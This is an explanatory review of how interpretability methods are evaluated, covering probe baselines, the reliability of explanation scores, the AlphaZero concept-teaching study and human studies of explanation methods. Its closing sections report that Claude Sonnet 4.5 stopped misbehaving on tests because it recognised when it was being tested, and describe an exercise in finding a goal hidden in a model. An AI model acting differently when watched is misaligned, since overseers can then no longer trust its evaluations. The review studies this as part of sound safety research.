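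The paper tries this on probes, simple classifiers that learn to read a property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT distinguished positive from negative film reviews much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer in 100 randomised copies. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers beat the random copies. The other layers also contain this information, but much of it is already available from the words themselves. Comparing with random copies shows how much the network has added to that information, whereas comparing with guessing also counts what was already in the words.

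Explanation scores should also be compared with scores from randomised copies of the network. The gap between the trained network's score and the copies' scores matters more than the trained network's score alone, and a small p-value shows only that the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. What the comparison tests depends on what is randomised. Randomising all the weights tests whether any training was needed, while randomising one block of layers tests whether that block matters. Rotating the representation tests whether the original axes are special, which is more useful for neurons than for dictionary elements.

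*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this test a low bar. A trained network can pass it even if the descriptions of its units are wrong, as when "the word 'stop'" scores as well as the correct description. Passing shows that training changed the score, but not which description is right.

### Scores that depend on the procedure

Two laboratories can also get different scores for the same element. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They varied the text collection, the random choice of activating passages, the language model that writes the descriptions, and the wording of the descriptions. For each, they calculated the reliability of the scores:

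reliability = (variance between elements) / (variance between elements + variance within an element)

A value near 1 means that elements keep their relative scores when the procedure changes, while a value near 0 means that the procedure swamps the differences between them. Estimates can come out slightly negative when there is no consistency at all. These are the results for Pythia-160M, the smaller of the two models they tested:

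| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Random choice of passages | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Model that writes the descriptions | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording of the descriptions | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

Scores depend heavily on which passages are randomly chosen, though they should not. For simulation and detection, the ten best elements in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as two random sets would, so anyone who picks elements for closer study from such a list is choosing largely at random. Sensitivity to the text collection is easier to defend, because an element for computer code should score differently on Wikipedia. But reliability was also poor between two collections of general web text.

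Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the autoencoder's design did, on every measure and in both models. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the choice of passages alone accounted for 59% of the variation, and the design for less than 7%. Differences between designs also depended on the measure. One pair of designs showed a small to medium difference on simulation and practically none on fuzzing.

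Some comparisons of averages are still useful. If the random choice of passages typically shifts an element's score by 0.15, it shifts the average over 250 elements by only about 0.01 (0.15/√250). The averages in the study were fairly stable. But changing the explainer or the text collection can shift all the scores at once, and testing more elements doesn't remove that error. Comparing two autoencoders therefore requires scoring both with the same procedure, and scores taken from different papers rarely meet that condition.

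van der Ben and colleagues point out that they studied reliability, not whether the scores measure interpretability. A test can be perfectly consistent and still measure the wrong thing. They rate fuzzing the least dependable measure overall, although it agreed best with people in Paulo and colleagues' study. The two results are compatible, because a score can match human ratings under one procedure and change under another.

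### Answers hidden in the layout

Some errors remain no matter how often a test is repeated. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined scores on Neuronpedia, a public website that stores descriptions of dictionary elements and their test results. In its stored fuzzing tests for GPT-2, the program that prepared the passages put an average of 1.9 marks on activating passages and 3.6 on the others. Chen wrote a rule that only counts marks, ignoring the description and the text. When given the number of marks that the program used for non-activating passages, the rule was right 96.9% of the time, compared with 83.8% for the language models that had judged the passages, with both kinds of passage weighted equally. A version that used only the unlabelled marks scored 90.2% on 500 new elements, compared with 84.4% for the language models. Its result on a small set of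 tests for another model was unclear.

Simulation tests had a similar flaw. The stored passages were 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of the activating ones, the strongest activation was on the ninth token. Always predicting an activation there, and nowhere else, would give an average correlation of 0.73.

These rules show that the tests can be passed without the description, but not that the language models passed them that way. To check, Chen gave activating and other passages the same pattern of marks. Counting marks then worked no better than guessing, but the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B hardly changed, so that judge had probably not relied on counting them. Another judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, accepted activating passages 24 percentage points less often when the middle token was unmarked. It may have been using the position of the marks, although such passages could also be harder to judge. Chen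 did not find that the flaws had changed the published rankings of elements or autoencoders.

A simple control is to give the judge the description of a different element. Chen did this on new passages in which the strongest activation could occur anywhere. Jev, a commercial model, achieved an average correlation of 0.33 when given the right description and 0.01 when given a wrong one. Llama 3.1 8B, which is much smaller than the 70B version, achieved 0.19 and 0.02. Both judges were clearly using the descriptions, though they scored much lower than the 0.73 available from the flawed layout.

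### Which problems a human study would share

A judge that differs from people is a problem only for automated scoring. GPT-5-mini may recognise a rare programming language or a Korean idiom that most people would miss. If so, a high score would overstate how well most people could understand the element. Testing people instead removes this error, provided they resemble the people who will use the descriptions.

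Using human participants would not solve the problem that Heap and colleagues found. A person told that an element responds to the word "nature" could easily pick out the passages that activate it, even if the network had random weights. The element would be interpretable in the sense that people can use its description, but the network would have learned nothing. Checking whether people agree with the language model judge wouldn't reveal this, because both would be right.

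*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts studies of what people understand from its statistical framework because their target is people rather than the network. This is reasonable for a study of whether people can use a description. But researchers usually also want to draw conclusions about the network, and then a human study needs random copies of the network as much as an automated one does. Bricken and colleagues' check on a model with shuffled weights would be stronger if people were tested on a mix of dictionary elements from that model and the trained one, without being told which model each element came from.

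People could also exploit the flaws in the layout. Participants who learn after each question whether they were right might notice that passages with many marks are usually wrong. An equivalent of Chen's control would be to give some participants the wrong description, much as Zimmermann and colleagues tested a group without reference images. Human scores would also depend on which passages were chosen, and averaging more people's answers about the same passages would not remove that error. Doing so requires new passages, which cost more when people have to read them.

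Researchers could use the entropy measure to help decide where to spend that money. People will probably do well on elements that respond to a single word, whether or not the network is trained. Elements in a trained network's later layers that respond to many different words are a better test, because a random network is less likely to produce them and a person has to understand what the words have in common.

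## Whether people can learn and use what a network represents

In most experiments so far, people had a minute or two to make sense of a unit or direction, and nobody taught them anything about it. These tests measure what people recognise right away, but people can learn to read things that baffle them at first, as medical students learn to read X-rays. They may also understand something without finding it useful.

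### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero is a chess program that learned only by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found many correspondences between its representations and human players' concepts (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players lack, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

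AlphaZero has a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure, which explores how the game might continue. In each position, the search produces a preferred line of play and several weaker ones. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept explains the preference and that the network represents it as a direction **v**. If **z**⁺ₜ is the network's representation after t moves of the preferred line, and **z**⁻ₜ is its representation after t moves of a weaker one, the direction must satisfy

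**v** · **z**⁺ₜ ≥ **v** · **z**⁻ₜ  for every t

Suppose a layer has two units. Along the preferred line the representation is (3, 1) and then (4, 2), and along the weaker line it is (1, 1) and then (1, 3). The first unit alone satisfies the condition, because its activation is higher on the preferred line both times. The second unit alone does not, because 2 is less than 3. Among the directions that qualify, the method picks the one with the smallest total weight, which tends to involve few units. (A direction with all its weights at zero would also qualify, so the calculation has to exclude it in practice.)

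Many of these directions match ideas that players already know, or apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues narrowed them down in three steps:

1. They used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one of them 75 rating points stronger, disagreed about the best move. This favours concepts that the program learned late in its training.
2. They checked whether another network could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in the concept's positions. It trained on some of these positions, and the researchers tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
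3. They ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from human games through the network and found the main directions in each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions reconstructed it better than the human ones did. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

Fewer than 2% of the candidates survived, so the study can't show that people could learn most of what AlphaZero represents.

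Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, with no name or description of the concept. Finally, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
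| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but the usual formula gives at least 0.32 for these counts. With the larger error, the gain would still be significant (p of about 0.02 at best), but much less decisively.

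A greater weakness is that the study describes no control group of players. Student networks that trained on a concept's own positions improved more than control networks that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Without a similar comparison for the grandmasters, we can't tell whether they learned these particular concepts or learned to look for strange moves in general. The later puzzles may also have been easier, since random ordering doesn't guarantee equal difficulty with four puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge these possibilities and call the study a proof of concept. They argue that players at this level already look for non-obvious moves, so a general hint should help them less than it would help others.

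The scores may also understate what the grandmasters learned. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), in the final phase they often mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose a different one.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on a natural square at once. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward to provoke a pawn move, then retreated to that square. The pawn move weakened the black king's position, which let White sacrifice the queen later. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. Yet the researchers could describe the concept only loosely, and said it was not immediately clear what its examples have in common. A person may therefore learn to use a direction that nobody can name, and such a direction would score poorly on any test that asks people to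 describe it.

If the improvement reflects learning, the grandmasters came to understand something in AlphaZero's representation although the network had not changed. Anyone who calls a representation interpretable therefore has to specify what the interpreter already knows and how much teaching they have had. Humphreys's definition of opacity allows for understanding to change over time in this way.

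The choice of interpreter also matters. Schut and colleagues recruited top grandmasters because they suspected that only players at the limit of human knowledge could learn these concepts. A beginner would probably learn little from the same puzzles. Experts and lay people scored about the same in Borowski and colleagues' image task, but those experts knew about neural networks, whereas the grandmasters knew the subject that the network had learned.

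### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples, without words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people will need new words for many of the concepts networks use. Familiar words can mislead, as with the "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI researchers reported in 2017, a unit whose activation largely tracked whether a text was positive or negative. The label suggests that the unit matches what people mean by sentiment. Hewitt and colleagues would call it sentiment_M, with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from the human concept in ways nobody has yet worked out.

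They think a new word succeeds if it is general enough to be useful often and specific enough to be informative. The learner must also be able to grasp the concept, which they say is why the chess study used grandmasters.

Hewitt and colleagues accept that people may always be able to combine existing words into a longer description instead of coining a new word, but they point out that long descriptions are hard to build on. For example, a speaker who has the word "house" can also form "houseboat" and "courthouse", which would be much harder with a paragraph about buildings that people live in.

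In one demonstration, researchers gave a language model new words by training only the numbers that represent each new word at the model's input. One word let them control the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied. These two words convey human concepts to the model, while a third, good_M, gives people a word for the model's own notion of a good answer.

Hewitt and colleagues note that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. One could test whether people had learned good_M by asking them, before and after a lesson, which answer in each new pair the model would rate higher. Even with lessons, people might be unable to learn some concepts, such as the image features that they can't perceive.

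New words would also complicate explanation scores. A judge can use a description only if it has learned the words in it. If a direction represents one thing that has no name, every short description in ordinary English may score badly, and researchers might wrongly conclude that the direction has no single meaning.

### Judging a model's decisions

People usually want explanations for a practical purpose, such as deciding whether to trust a prediction. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested whether four ways of explaining an image network's decisions help people do this, in 19 studies with 950 online participants. GradCAM and BagNet produce heat maps of the regions that supported a prediction. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of the photograph with small image patches that the network learned as typical of a category. All four explain single decisions, but the learned patches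 resemble the example images that people see when they interpret a unit.

In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible answers and tried to pick the correct one, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table gives results for photographs of birds. Participants did not see the species names, so they could not rely on what they knew about birds. The last column covers only photographs that the network had classified correctly.

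| Method | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Correct answer picked out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72% | 67% | 71% |
| BagNet | 76% | 58% | 46% |
| ProtoPNet | 73% | 54% | 55% |
| ProtoTree | 66% | 63% | 34% |

Participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions with every method, which Kim, Meister and colleagues attribute to confirmation bias. The study had no group without explanations, because with the names hidden, those people would have had nothing to judge by. The results therefore can't separate trust produced by the explanations from a general tendency to believe a computer.

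The methods also rank differently on the two tasks. When people saw one prediction at a time, GradCAM did little to help them tell correct predictions from wrong ones, and only ProtoTree did worse. When they could compare four answers, GradCAM did best, but it helped only when the network was right. On photographs the network had misclassified, people with GradCAM's heat maps found the correct answer 26% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed.

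ProtoTree is designed to be interpretable, in that anyone can follow its steps and see which patches it matched. But its similarity scores had almost no correlation (0.06) with people's ratings of how similar the patches looked. Participants could use a simple decision tree, so the tree itself was probably not the problem. Even when people can see all of a network's steps, they may not understand why it scores two patches as similar.

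### Learning to predict a model

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether explanations teach people something that they can apply later. Over three sessions, participants studied 15 photographs with the network's decisions. Some also saw heat maps from one of six methods. After each session, everyone predicted the network's decisions on seven new photographs, without heat maps. As in the chess study, people had to carry what they had learned over to new cases, but this experiment had control groups. The measure of success was

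utility = (accuracy after training with heat maps) / (accuracy after training without them)

The experiment had 1,150 participants and three pairs of categories. In the table, accuracy is the average over the three sessions.

| What the network had to distinguish | Accuracy without heat maps | Accuracy with the best method | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 62% | 82% (GradCAM) | 1.34 |
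| Leaves from two plant families | 75% | 85% (SmoothGrad) | 1.13 |
| Kit foxes and red foxes | 60% | 60% (Saliency) | 1.00 |

The husky network had learned to rely on the background, such as snow or grass. A heat map that highlights the background reveals this, and participants could then apply the rule to new photographs. Another group saw heat maps unrelated to the network, which gave no clear benefit in any of the three cases, so the gains did not come merely from having something extra to look at.

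No method helped participants with the foxes, and Colin, Fel and colleagues suggest this is because the heat maps highlighted regions that looked much alike in both species. Knowing that the network used the ears doesn't help someone who can't tell which feature of the ears it used. Interpreting units or directions might supply that information. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with descriptions of units instead of heat maps.

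The study also found that a common automatic measure did not predict which methods would help people. The measure removes the pixels that a heat map marks as important and records how far the network's score falls. Methods that did well on it were no more useful to people than other methods, and perhaps slightly less useful. This fits step 3 of the argument, because the measure can show that a heat map is accurate without showing that anyone can learn from it.

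### When people have their own decision to make

Predicting a network's output is still an artificial task. A doctor who uses a diagnostic program wants to make the right diagnosis, and may barely glance at the program's explanation. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared predicting an AI's output with using the AI to make a decision. Participants saw photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether the share of fat was above a certain level. The AI was right 75% of the time. It explained its judgements with either photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

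In the simplified task, participants learned a meal's true fat content and predicted what the AI would say. In the realistic task, they saw the AI's recommendation and decided for themselves whether the meal's fat content was above the level. Participants trusted and preferred explanations that showed similar meals in the simplified task, but explanations that listed ingredients in the realistic one. Yet in the realistic task, they noticed the AI's errors more often when they were shown similar meals. A designer who relied on the ratings from that task would therefore have chosen the explanation that made errors harder to notice.

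Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the simplified task gives misleading results because it makes people study the explanations, whereas people making their own decisions often don't make that effort. The prediction experiments on units could mislead in the same way, since participants had little to do except compare images. A unit's interpretability score measures what people can work out when they pay attention, which may be more than an engineer with hundreds of units to check would notice. The evidence for this is indirect, because the AI in Buçinca and colleagues' study was simulated and had no representation to interpret.

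### Progress on practical problems

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team proposed in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the whole field be judged by its results. The team says it has given up on fully reverse-engineering networks. It now works on problems that matter for the safety of future AI and measures progress with tasks that have clear outcomes on current models.

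The team came to this view through its work with sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 getting them to reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer active elements, but later felt it had learned little about whether they were useful. It learned more from practical tasks. The team had expected classifiers built on dictionary elements to cope better with unfamiliar data, but this mostly proved false. Sparse autoencoders did, however, help researchers discover things they had not been looking for, such as an internal signal for whether a model can recall facts about a person or place.

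The DeepMind team's main example comes from Anthropic. Before releasing the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the model's rate of misbehaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. Researchers derived a direction for this recognition from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. The DeepMind team stresses that the researchers understood very little of what was happening inside the model, and that dictionary elements worked no better than this simple direction.

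### Useful without being understood

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that a fix may stop working for unknown reasons if nobody knows why it works. People who understand why a method works have a better chance of seeing which changes will break it. This matters most for future models, which may differ greatly from those researchers can test today.

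In the Sonnet 4.5 example, the figure of 8% is informative only if the direction represents recognising a test. If subtracting it also made the model more inclined to misbehave, the figure would be too high. The DeepMind team thinks this is unlikely, but ruling it out requires knowing more about what the direction represents. The practical result therefore depends on an interpretation of the direction, although the researchers did not need a complete one.

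*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) adds that practical tests change which research continues. Methods that inspect a network's internals have to compete with methods that need fewer resources and only look at its outputs. If researchers keep the methods that score best, they will select for performance on the task, and understanding may not improve.

According to Gao, researchers could also measure understanding by describing what activates each feature, replacing the real activations with ones predicted from the descriptions, and checking whether the model still works as well. Tigges and colleagues later did something similar for single neurons. Like an explanation score, this test doesn't show whether a person could follow the descriptions. One reader objected in the comments that no human could keep all the detail of such a model in mind, so people probably can't fully understand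 it.

Google DeepMind's team replies to the general worry by saying that a practical task can test understanding. In one exercise, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and colleagues who did not know the goal tried to discover it. The exercise has a correct answer and requires people to find out something about the model. But the team points out that the colleagues also had a set of training documents, a few of which were obviously suspicious, so some solutions amounted to a clever text search.

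To separate usefulness from understanding, an experimenter could ask engineers to correct a model's fault by changing one direction. Some would get an accurate description of the direction, some a wrong one and some none. If all three groups corrected the fault equally well, the direction would be useful, but their success would not be evidence that they understood it. The experimenter could then ask them to predict what else the change would affect, such as the model's answers on an unrelated subject. If an accurate description gives people any understanding, the engineers who received one should predict better than the others.
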